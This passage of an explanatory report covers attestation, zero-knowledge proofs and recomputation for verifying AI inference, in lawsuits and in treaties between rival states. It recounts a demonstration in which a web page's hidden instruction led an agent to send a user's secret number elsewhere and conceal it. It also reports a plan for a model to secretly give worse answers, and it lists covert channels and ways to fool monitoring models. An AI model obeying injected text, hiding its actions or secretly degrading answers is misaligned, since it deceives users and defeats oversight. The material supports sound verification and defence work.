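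The manufacturer would send its prompt, the salt and the documents to the attested hardware. If it used a commercial model, the model's provider could send the weights. Neither would see the other's secrets, whereas with a zero-knowledge proof the provider would have to make the proof itself.

The program would hash the salt and prompt and stop if the result did not match the code from March. It would check the documents against the committed list in the same way, run the model, and sign this record:

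Sign(M, nonce, c, D, W, Y)

Here *M* is the measurement, *c* is the code for the prompt, *D* and *W* are the codes for the documents and the weights, and *Y* is the list of 200,000 decisions. The customers would learn that the committed prompt had produced these decisions, but would not see the prompt. The program would also have to withhold the model's written reasons from the customers.

Bicakci designed a similar record for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency wants to hide its scoring rubric so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to it. Applicants want to know that the agency applied the declared rubric to the file they submitted. The agency therefore publishes hashes of the approved model, rubric and software in advance. A short rubric would need a salted hash, so that applicants couldn't guess the text and check their guesses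 against the hash. The protected program signs a record of each evaluation, which an appeals board can check without reading the rubric.

Before the model reads an application, the agency removes hidden text, because an applicant could use white letters on a white page to tell the model to give full marks. This cleaning happens outside the protected area, where a dishonest employee could also delete a strong paragraph. The signed record therefore includes hashes of both the original file and the cleaned text, so an auditor can repeat the cleaning and compare the results.

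The manufacturer's review has the same weak point. Software has to convert scanned pages and attachments into text, and a bad conversion could give the model a blank page. The company should either do the conversion inside the protected area or commit to the original files as well. Bicakci did not test the grant design or measure its cost.

### Tests in which both sides have a secret

When an outside auditor tests an AI company's model, the company wants to hide the model's weights and the auditor wants to hide the test questions. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), both sides send their encrypted material into a protected area, which runs the test and releases only an overall score. It also publishes a signed record linking the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

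To show that the public gets the audited model, the company also runs the public version in a protected area, which checks that its hash matches the audited model's and signs each reply.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which ran the model on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, the type of chip normally used for AI. They gave a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It handled 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected GPU. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for an ordinary processor without the protection.)

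At that rate, the manufacturer's review would take one machine about 14 years and cost about $47,500, assuming again that the prompt and an average document total 4,096 tokens. That is over five times the estimate for zero-knowledge proofs. Schnabl and colleagues expected protected GPUs to reduce the cost to as little as five times that of an ordinary GPU run.

Compression also lowered the model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 58.9% to 51.4%. The protected area can prove that it made the small model from the large one, but not that the two behave alike.

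OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has worked on such tests for several years. Its *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute that used the protected mode of an Nvidia H100 GPU. According to the group's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that 2024 trial used GPT-2 and questions from a public biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

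In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an auditing organization, had each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined adds that Google could not see the responses either. But the tests ran on Google Cloud, so the evaluators relied on protected machines run by the company they were testing.

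Tinfoil (2026), which sells private computing services, calls such an arrangement a *verifiable clean room*. The customers could run their 50 test emails against the manufacturer's secret prompt in one. The manufacturer would never see the emails, so it could not learn from them what the customers suspected. The same program could also run a prompt written by the customers on all 200,000 documents and report only how often the two prompts disagreed. Earlier, a neutral person had to hold both prompts to make this comparison.

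A language model could act as the neutral party. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a design in which both sides sign a plan, a model carries it out inside the protected area, and each side receives only the agreed outputs. For example, the model could read the manufacturer's prompt and answer whether the prompt excludes early discussions with distributors. But the model is public, so the manufacturer could test prompts on its own copy until it found a wording that the model misread.

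### Models that do not fit in the protected area

The largest models run on many chips, and the protection may not cover every chip. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May workshop on checking AI development, reports that current systems are typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. A test published in November 2026 ran a much smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, on a single protected H100.

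Support also varies by chip type. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes two approaches: building the protection into the AI chip, or connecting the chip to a protected area on an ordinary processor. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* reported that Google's TPU chips did not yet have built-in support. Anthropic runs its models on TPUs as well as on chips from Amazon and Nvidia, so a method that works only on Nvidia's chips would not cover all of its AI runs.

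*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the size problem by running only the check on a protected processor. Ordinary chips run the model and save the values that pass from one group of layers to the next. The company sends the verifier hashes of those values, and the verifier picks some groups at random. The protected processor then loads only those layers, repeats the calculation and reports whether the results match.

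The method also works for *fine-tuning* (further training of an existing model). In tests on the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B, it made fine-tuning take 11% to 28% longer. The company had to store 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, and each check took 30 seconds to two minutes.

If the verifier checks a share π of the blocks and *k* of them are false, the chance of catching at least one is about:

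1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false, checking just 10 gives about a 65% chance of catching at least one. But the manufacturer might need to falsify only 20 blocks, one per email, to change the decisions on 20 emails about the March dinner. The customers would then have to check about 14% of all the blocks in the review to have a 95% chance of catching at least one false block.

The check also has to allow for rounding differences between the two types of processor. Jin and colleagues found that with the 16-bit numbers many models use, this allowance was large enough to hide a deliberate change to an answer, so they recommend 32-bit numbers. Their design hides the model's weights from a client who already knows the input, so the manufacturer would also need to salt the hashes to protect its prompt.

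### Recording everything that leaves

A protected area does not by itself stop the program inside from sending data out. An AI agent may need to search the web, and the AI provider may want reports to monitor safety or diagnose faults. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) allows such messages only if the user can see them afterwards. Before the program sends anything derived from the user's data, it must record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that runs in a separate protected area, then wait for confirmation.

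The log numbers each user's records and signs the latest number. If the provider deletes record 12 of 40, the user will notice the gap. The provider could also try to keep two logs and show the user the harmless one, so the user checks that the log they are reading has the same identifying key as the program.

In one demonstration, a user gave an agent a secret reference number and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address and not mention it. The agent sent the number and told the user only the opening hours, but the log showed the message containing the number.

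Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks on the protected H100 with and without the log. The average task took 154.34 seconds with the log and 153.66 without it, a difference of 0.44%. Both versions ran in protected mode, so the difference reflects only the time added by logging. All 13,402 requests that the agent sent to outside tools matched a record in the log.

A log like this would show whether the AI provider had taken parts of the manufacturer's prompt for use in a fault report. But the manufacturer would learn this only after the provider had received them.

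### Anthropic's work on provable inference

*Provable inference* means showing that a model's output came from a particular set of weights. Attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and recomputation could each do this. In April 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a prototype by September 30. Anthropic's *Previous goals* explains that the company was worried about sophisticated attackers secretly modifying its models after training.

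Anthropic considers the goal met. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the prototype works on the systems that run the company's models in normal use and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing the prototype, the company began signing all the model text that passes through its internal systems, and this caught one extremely rare, harmless error. In October, Anthropic renamed the project "inference verification" because it thought "provable inference" suggested too narrow an approach.

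This work is mainly for Anthropic's own security. The company has released FlashProve for others to try, but the roadmap includes no commitment to give customers signatures they can check. A litigant using Claude for document review could not yet count on such evidence.

### Approved code can still be inadequate

The customers' expert has to read the review program carefully, because attestation shows only that the approved code ran. *Is private inference real yet?*, a review of services that offer private use of AI models, reports that in May 2026 the models one service ran through a company called Phala started from software that let the operator log in to the machine. That software was part of the measurement, so a user who checked only that the measurement matched would have found nothing wrong.

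An AI system's answers can change even when its weights don't, so checking the weights isn't enough. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes how Anthropic announced in June 2026 that its Claude Fable model would secretly give worse answers if a classifier detected someone using it to develop advanced AI. One possible method was to modify the user's prompt, which would leave the weights unchanged. After public criticism, Anthropic instead had the system visibly switch to another model for those requests. In the manufacturer's review, the measurement would therefore have to cover the model and every filter and hidden instruction that could affect a decision.

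The approved value matters just as much, because customers could not rely on a match if the manufacturer could change that value without telling them. Bicakci sees the same conflict of interest in a grant agency keeping its own list of approved versions and would prefer an independent body to keep the list.

### What happens outside the protected machine

The processor can't attest to what the manufacturer did on other computers. Before committing to a prompt, the manufacturer's lawyers could try 50 versions on an ordinary machine and choose the one that rejected the largest number of embarrassing emails. The attested run would correctly show that the manufacturer had used the committed prompt. The manufacturer could also leave a manager's mailbox off the list of documents.

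It might also repeat the attested run and send the customers only the most favorable result. The commitments prevent it from changing the prompt or documents between runs, but a language model's answers can still vary if the software picks words at random. The review program should therefore fix the random choices in advance, and the customers should accept only one run.

### Trusting the chip maker

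The signature is reliable only if no one misuses the chip maker's signing keys. Someone who obtained those keys could certify a fake processor, which would then falsely report that it was running the approved program. A large chip maker has little reason to help one side cheat in an ordinary lawsuit, but rival states can't assume that it wouldn't help one of them.

The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary also notes that these systems typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Evidence from the manufacturer would therefore be more convincing if the review ran in a neutral company's data center rather than on the manufacturer's own machines.

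Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on protected hardware from different makers, so that each verifier can rely on the hardware it trusts. This makes a false result less likely but puts the secrets at greater risk, because a flaw in any one of the systems could expose them.

### Attestation compared with zero-knowledge proofs

| | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed, compared with an ordinary run | Perhaps 5 times on protected GPUs | About 70 to 90 times in recent systems |
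| What the verifier must trust | The chip maker, its keys and the approved program | The mathematics and the checking software |
| Where the secrets go | Into a protected machine, which someone else may own | They can stay with the party that makes the proof |
| What the verifier learns | The outputs and codes that the program releases | The statement proved, including any public outputs |
| Main technical limit | The model has to fit in the protected area | Most systems need a whole-number version of the model |

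The proofs still cost considerably more. Solberg's tests of Sable imply that an ordinary run of its 32-billion-parameter model takes about one second per document, or about $140 for the manufacturer's 200,000 documents. Five times that would be $700, compared with roughly $8,800 for the proofs. But Bicakci's statement in April that such proofs were "computationally prohibitive" for models of this size no longer holds.

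Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can hide the prompt equally well if they work as intended. A break in the hardware's protected area could reveal the secrets and let someone forge the result. With a zero-knowledge proof, a manufacturer that has the model's weights never has to put its prompt on anyone else's machine, and a dishonest chip maker can't help the manufacturer cheat.

The customers could also ask for both an attestation and zero-knowledge proofs. The manufacturer could run the whole review in a protected area, using the whole-number version of the model, and then provide zero-knowledge proofs for 300 documents that the customers choose at random. For about $13 more, the customers would probably find out if someone had forged the attestation and changed 1% of the decisions.

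## Verification between rival laboratories and states

Customers who suspect that an attestation is forged can also ask for zero-knowledge proofs, and a judge can punish the manufacturer for cheating. But rival states have no judge above them, and each would suspect the other's government of tampering with any processor it could reach, so neither would accept a signature from the other's chips. The main alternative is recomputation, in which the prover records what its AI systems do and someone re-runs a random sample. This is difficult to arrange without showing the verifier the records or letting the prover fake the result.

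### What rival laboratories might show each other

Verification is easier between two laboratories in one country than between two states, because the laboratories can sign a contract that a court will enforce. Amodo, an engineering firm that develops verification hardware, gives examples of claims a laboratory might want to prove in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. These include that certain chips only run finished models and don't train new ones, that the model on those chips passed agreed safety tests, or that a training run used the agreed code and data.

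Proving which version of a model is running may be the best place to start. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, this looks feasible with current methods, and laboratories have their own reason to want it, since it would help them detect insiders who tamper with a model.

Laboratories that buy chips from the same maker, and trust it, could rely on attestation. Attestation from Google would be less convincing because Google designs its own TPU chips and competes with the laboratories it would be trying to reassure.

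Rivals could also share an auditor. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company will work with an "independent external auditor" to assess its internal controls, and that a committee of its board will review the findings. This may reassure a company's own directors, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would need to see some of the findings too.

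A September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026) calls on laboratories to negotiate a shared framework for the pace of development, which third parties could verify. But competitors that agree to slow down may violate antitrust law. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who supports preparing for a slowdown but says that coordinating one "comes with a host of eg antitrust issues". An auditor that reported only whether each company had complied would keep the companies from exchanging business secrets, but their agreement to slow down might still need the government's approval.

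### What states would need

The most detailed plan for checks between hostile states is *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya assumes that the prover is a government working secretly with all its domestic companies, and that the verifier is another such alliance, which wants to steal the prover's models and data during the check.

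The two countries might agree to run only approved models, including inside their own laboratories, and to ban certain uses, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. They might also agree to limit training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the two countries lead a coalition to cap the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research. Verification is central to this plan because the parties don't trust each other.

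Cankaya argues that rough totals, such as the amount of computing a country uses for training, would not be enough to determine whether it was obeying rules like these. The hardest violation to detect is an approved model doing forbidden work, because everything about the run looks normal except the text. The verifier therefore needs evidence about individual runs.

Attestation could supply that evidence if both sides trusted the chip, but Cankaya doubts they ever could. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any parts. Even an electron microscope would have difficulty finding the change.

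The verifier does have one advantage. A state that signs an agreement and then cheats usually wants to keep the cheating secret, so a single discovery can ruin its plan. Cryptographers call such a cheater a *covert adversary*. Cheating doesn't pay when:

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

A verifier can deter violations without making every one impossible. If a state that got caught would lose ten times what it hoped to gain, a detection rate just above 10% would be enough to deter it.

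### What nuclear inspectors have tried

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. Under a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*). The inspectors could look for banned missiles without learning everything that happened inside the factories.

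Checking a warhead is harder, because the measurements that show it is genuine also reveal its design. An *information barrier* puts a computer between the detector and the inspector. In one such system, CIVET, jointly developed software analyzes the warhead's radiation, and the inspector sees only a pass or a fail. Both sides still have to trust the computer. Cankaya notes that researchers have tried for about thirty years to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

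In 2014, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a zero-knowledge check that never records the secret measurement. The warhead's owner first secretly loads each detector with a count equal to a fixed total minus the expected reading. Inspectors then fire neutrons through the warhead at the detectors. If a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons through to one detector, the owner loads 700, and the inspectors read 1,000. They read 1,000 at every other detector too, so they learn nothing about the design. A fake that let 450 through to the same detector would give a reading of 1,150.

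The owner could try to hide the fake by loading 550 instead. To guard against this, the inspectors bring out two warheads, at least one of which they know to be genuine, and decide at random which set of detectors to use with each. If the owner has prepared a special set for the fake, that set has a one-in-two chance of being used with the genuine warhead and giving the wrong total. Researchers later tested the idea on metal cubes.

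A data center is much more complicated to inspect than a chemical weapons facility. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. The rules of the chemical weapons treaty have also stayed largely the same since 1997, while AI inspectors would have to keep revising theirs. Recruiting inspectors may also be difficult, because international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

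### Hashes outside, secrets inside

Suppose the United States and China agree that their data centers may run only approved models, and Chinese inspectors want to check an American one. Under Cankaya's design, the check would work like this:

1. The inspectors install *network taps*, devices that copy passing traffic, on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. A tap hashes everything that passes, including users' requests and the model's answers.
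2. Only the hashes leave the building. Both countries store them. The American operator keeps the traffic itself and writes a list, called a *manifest*, of what it says each stretch of traffic contains.
3. Days or months later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The operator has to bring the matching traffic into a sealed room inside its own data center.
4. Computers in the room check the traffic against the hashes, piece together the request and the answer, and run the model again. They then check whether the model was on the approved list and whether the use was allowed.
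5. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room. It might list the challenged hashes and report no problem, or point to the hashes of suspicious data.

The hashes work like the manufacturer's commitment to its prompt. Once the hashes have left the building, the operator can't rewrite a conversation to hide something. If the operator can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check, regardless of its explanation.

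Keeping the tap separate from the analysis also makes the tap easier to secure. The tap does one simple job in fixed circuits, so it has no software to attack. All the complicated analysis happens in the room, where the two sides can later install better software and run it on old records, so a cheater would have to fool programs written after it cheated.

Some of those programs would probably be language models, because simple rules can't recognize every attempt at fraud or weapons research. A prover could hide instructions in the traffic to mislead a model inspecting it. The model's answer must also be short, since a free-form explanation could reveal the secrets. Cankaya mentions one existing design, Agentic Witnessing, in which a model reads private files and can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

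### How each side checks the other's devices

The American operator would let a rival's devices handle its most valuable data. To check that a Chinese tap sends out only hashes, the operator attaches a *fiber splitter*, a simple piece of glass that divides the light in two, to the tap's outgoing cable. Both countries then receive the same signal. The operator calculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with what the tap sent.

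A malicious tap could still hide a message in the exact timing or color of the light. To prevent this, the operator converts the signal to electricity and resends it with a new laser at times it chooses. The operator could change the hashes during this step, so a second splitter sends a copy of the outgoing signal back to the Chinese tap, which checks that nothing has changed. Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, and both need to inspect only simple parts, such as the glass splitters and the devices that let light travel in only one direction.

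The sealed room holds at least three computers built with parts from different suppliers. Each country trusts one of them, and a third party provides another. They all receive the same data, and nothing leaves the room until their verdicts match. If the Chinese computer outputs part of a model, that output won't match the others and won't leave the room.

Chips fast enough to re-run a large model are too complex for any country to trust completely. Each country therefore pairs a fast chip with a small, simple device that it does trust. The simple device gives the fast chip the model and the request but withholds the answer that the operator claims the model produced. The fast chip has to do the calculation because it has no answer to copy, and the simple device then compares the result with the claimed answer.

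This arrangement can still leak one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question about the model. Suppose the Chinese computer has secret instructions to give a wrong verdict if the American model has more than five trillion parameters. If the model is that large, the verdicts won't match and none will leave the room, which will tell the inspectors that the model exceeds the threshold.

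A single fault could reveal more than one bit if its timing is part of the message. For example, choosing which of 1,024 checks a computer breaks down during could convey ten bits. Cankaya proposes agreeing on a maximum fault rate and investigating any device that exceeds it. A few bits would reveal almost nothing about a model's weights, but they could answer a well-chosen question about its design.

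### A gateway for the whole data center

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap for an entire data center in more detail. The proposed *Secure Gateway Device* would sit inside the building, just after the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic, and hash all data entering or leaving.

Hashing alone wouldn't stop the operator from smuggling out the results of forbidden work, because the operator could encode them in fields of network messages that the sender can fill with almost any number. The gateway replaces these numbers with random ones, but each country has to be sure that the other didn't choose the replacements. They can use a *coin-flip protocol*, in which one side commits to a secret number, the other announces its own, and the first then reveals its number. The combination of the two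 is random as long as at least one side chose randomly.

The gateway is meant to stop the results of forbidden work from getting out unrecorded, but it can't detect the work while it is happening. Cankaya and colleagues also rely on other safeguards, including guards who make sure that no cable bypasses the gateway and rules against sending out unnecessary data, such as precise chip temperatures, that could carry a hidden message. They have designed the gateway but not built it, and they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

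### Why the answers have to be repeatable

Recomputation is much more useful if an honest re-run gives exactly the same output. Rounding makes this difficult, as it does for zero-knowledge proofs. If a chip that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the software and how much work the chips are doing at once.

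If verifiers accept small differences, a cheater could change the software or run extra work and blame the mismatch on rounding. It could also send a coded message by choosing between two words whenever the model rated them almost equally likely. Statistical methods can limit how much information leaks this way but can't reduce it to zero.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whether the differences were random. The tests ran several families of models, including Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek, on rented Nvidia chips with ordinary software, usually with texts of about 10,000 tokens. When the model, chip type, software and division of work between chips stayed the same, repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit, as did runs on two different chips of the same type.

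The results often changed with the *batch size*, the number of requests the chip processed at once. The content of the other requests made no difference. An operator could therefore make a run repeatable by also recording the batch size at each step, without revealing what other users had asked.

A few models, including Kimi-K2-Thinking, were exceptions. They stored their weights as compressed whole numbers and used software that added results in the order they arrived, which changed from run to run. For Qwen3-8B, switching to different software removed the problem.

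Cankaya then wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. With it, a country could re-run the work in the sealed room without using its rival's chips, or any AI chips at all. The program matched the real chips exactly on the main parts of Qwen3-4B, a small model. One test of the attention calculation compared 71 million values and found no differences.

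The experiments covered only Nvidia chips and finished models. Training uses more operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers have repeatable alternatives. The program also doesn't yet handle *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Most leading models are of this type. The mixture-of-experts models tested, apart from Kimi, did give repeatable results on real chips.

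Exact repeatability can also help expose hidden work. If an operator says that a chip was handling 16 requests at once when it was handling 20, a re-run with 16 may show different rounding. Some developers now use software that gives the same answer for any batch size, which makes re-running simpler but removes this evidence. An agreement might therefore require software whose rounding varies with batch size.

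A special master who re-ran the manufacturer's committed prompt on a sample of documents would also need to know the software, chip type and batch sizes used in the original review, so the manufacturer or its AI provider would have to record them during that review.

### How many runs to check

If a share *p* of the recorded runs breaks the rules and the verifier challenges *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is:

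1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.1% and 3,000 challenges, the probability is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. As with samples of documents, the total number has little effect on this result.

| Random challenges | Chance of finding a violation if 1% of runs break the rules | If 0.1% do | If 0.001% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 3% |
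| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 99.995% | 10% |

The checks need little computing. Cankaya calculates that re-running 3,200 requests of average length on a large model would occupy about three powerful server processors for a day. Imitating the AI chips' rounding would require at least ten times as much computing, which is still tiny compared with the capacity of a data center with 200,000 AI chips.

A small percentage can still be a lot of forbidden work, however. Cankaya estimates that a fleet of that size might handle about 17 billion requests a day. If 0.001% of them broke the rules, that would be 170,000 violations a day, and 3,000 challenges would have only a 3% chance of finding one. If the cheating continued for 100 days, with 3,000 challenges each day, the chance of finding at least one violation would rise to about 95%. But a state that needed only one day of forbidden work would probably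 not be caught.

The formula also assumes that the inspectors recognize every violation they check. If a prover can disguise half of its forbidden requests, the verifier needs twice as many challenges.

### Runs that nobody recorded

A random sample can include only recorded runs. If the United States secretly put 20,000 chips in a building without taps, Chinese inspectors could challenge every hash from official US data centers and find nothing wrong.

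*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four parts: confirming that declared work ran as claimed, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centers did no undeclared work, and that no large data centers are hidden. A sensible cheater will exploit whichever part is weakest, so even excellent recomputation of declared work is of little use if a country can hide a large data center.

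Within a known data center, the verifier could look for computing capacity that the declared work doesn't use. If that work explains only half of the electricity the chips used, the operator would need to account for the rest. Power readings reveal much less about the operator's secrets than a record of network traffic, but they are also less precise.

A verifier can also test the computers' memory by filling it with random data and then asking for pieces of that data without warning. If the operator has deleted some of the data to make room for a secret model, it can't supply the deleted pieces. If it has moved the data to a disk, the answer arrives late, because a disk takes several microseconds to respond and main memory takes about a tenth of one. Filling the memory of a group of servers would interrupt their normal work for tens of minutes, and filling their disks as well would take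 hours. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbor's by timing alone.

None of these tests can find a building the inspectors have never heard of. States would need intelligence agencies, satellite images, records of chip sales and whistleblowers to do that. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which are difficult to hide. They don't claim that the same methods would reliably catch small projects, and they acknowledge that an advanced model could be dangerous even if a state ran it on only a few chips.

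### How long it might take

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and concluded that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical and use security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and espionage.

The layers that rely on people could be ready soonest, but their success would depend on how many staff knew about the cheating and how loyal those staff were. Cheaters could probably evade the technical layers until researchers solved a long list of problems, and Baker and colleagues did not say how long that would take.

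In 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, estimated what states could verify immediately and what they could verify after five years of serious effort:

| Type of agreement | At the time | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
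| Regulate AI in weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The estimate for data centers is fairly optimistic, given that Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that a country could train a large model across many small data centers and that its military would use AI for secret work. But the five-year estimate would apply only if states installed monitoring hardware and built a data center that both sides had inspected, where they could analyze confidential records.

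Cankaya would instead put a small sealed room in every monitored data center, so that secret data never has to leave its owner's site. This would create many more rooms to guard, and a leak from any one of them could expose a valuable model. Cankaya also wants a system that states could build mostly from parts already on sale and install within weeks or months. Installing the hardware that quickly seems possible, but proving that it can withstand another government's attacks would probably take much longer.

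### False alarms and attribution

Even an honest operator will sometimes fail a check because of a software bug or a damaged file. If the verifier makes 3,000 checks a day and one in 100,000 goes wrong by accident, there will be about eleven false alarms a year. If each one led to an accusation of cheating, the agreement wouldn't last long. But if the two sides got used to dismissing them, a cheater could pass off a real violation as another malfunction.

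Cankaya recommends testing the system to learn how often it fails and why. The two sides should also agree beforehand on a series of steps, each revealing more than the last, to determine whether a failure came from technical error or bad faith. For example, they might repeat the check on new equipment, then examine the records from the same hour, and finally let inspectors from a third country see the disputed request. Cankaya does not specify the steps, which may be as hard to negotiate as the rules.

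An agreement with many members might need a neutral organization to run this process. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states inspect each other directly in 95% of cases under two-party treaties, but that inspectors from an institution are involved in 47% of cases under larger treaties. An institution's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also suggest that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection, because states have often been unwilling to accuse a violator with a powerful ally.

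### Side channels, cost and military secrets

An operator could avoid the taps by sending information through radio waves, sound or the power supply. Blocking every such *side channel* would be extremely expensive. Cankaya therefore aims to keep the hidden traffic below about a thousand bits per second, using shielding, filters and radio noise.

Limiting outgoing data to a thousand bits per second would protect against the theft of a model far better than it would prevent forbidden use. At that rate, smuggling out a model with a trillion parameters, at eight bits each, would take about 250 years. But a secret AI system could still send out more than ten million characters of text a day, including plans, computer code or research results.

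The sealed room needs stricter protection because the verifier's computers handle the operator's secrets there, and leaking even a few bits might matter. The room may be as small as three racks of equipment, so it is easier to guard than a whole data center.

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors. For a data center with $10 billion of equipment, those limits would be $1 billion and $100 million. The operator would also have to store its traffic for as long as the verifier could challenge it. Nobody has built enough of the system to know the real cost.

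Military AI may be the hardest problem. If an agreement exempts it, a state can move forbidden work into a military data center that inspectors can't enter. If the agreement covers it, each state has to let its rival install devices in some of its most secret buildings. Harack and colleagues expect little progress on AI in weapons even after five years, for political reasons as much as technical ones. An exemption capped at a fixed number of chips might be easier to accept, but the verifier would have to count chips in places it can't inspect.

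### What exists so far

Many of the parts are already used for other purposes. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, has used 60 specialized devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic, and police use similar equipment for lawful wiretaps. But these users don't expect a foreign government to attack the devices, and the people who read the copied traffic are allowed to see it.

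Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It uses DiFR, a statistical method that allows for small differences between the original run and the repeat. Amodo is also working on hashing network traffic, wiping memory and identifying workloads from their power use.

Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team is trying to defeat the equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes even bad results, which makes this a better test than a demonstration by the inventors. Neither project is a complete system of the kind Cankaya describes, and the *AViD Workshop 2026* summary concluded in May that many approaches were not ready for large-scale use.

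On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and thezvi counted 1,224 signatures a day later.

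The letter argued that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to do so together. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By September, Amodei (2026) had gone further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models become more capable, because work on the risks needs time to catch up.
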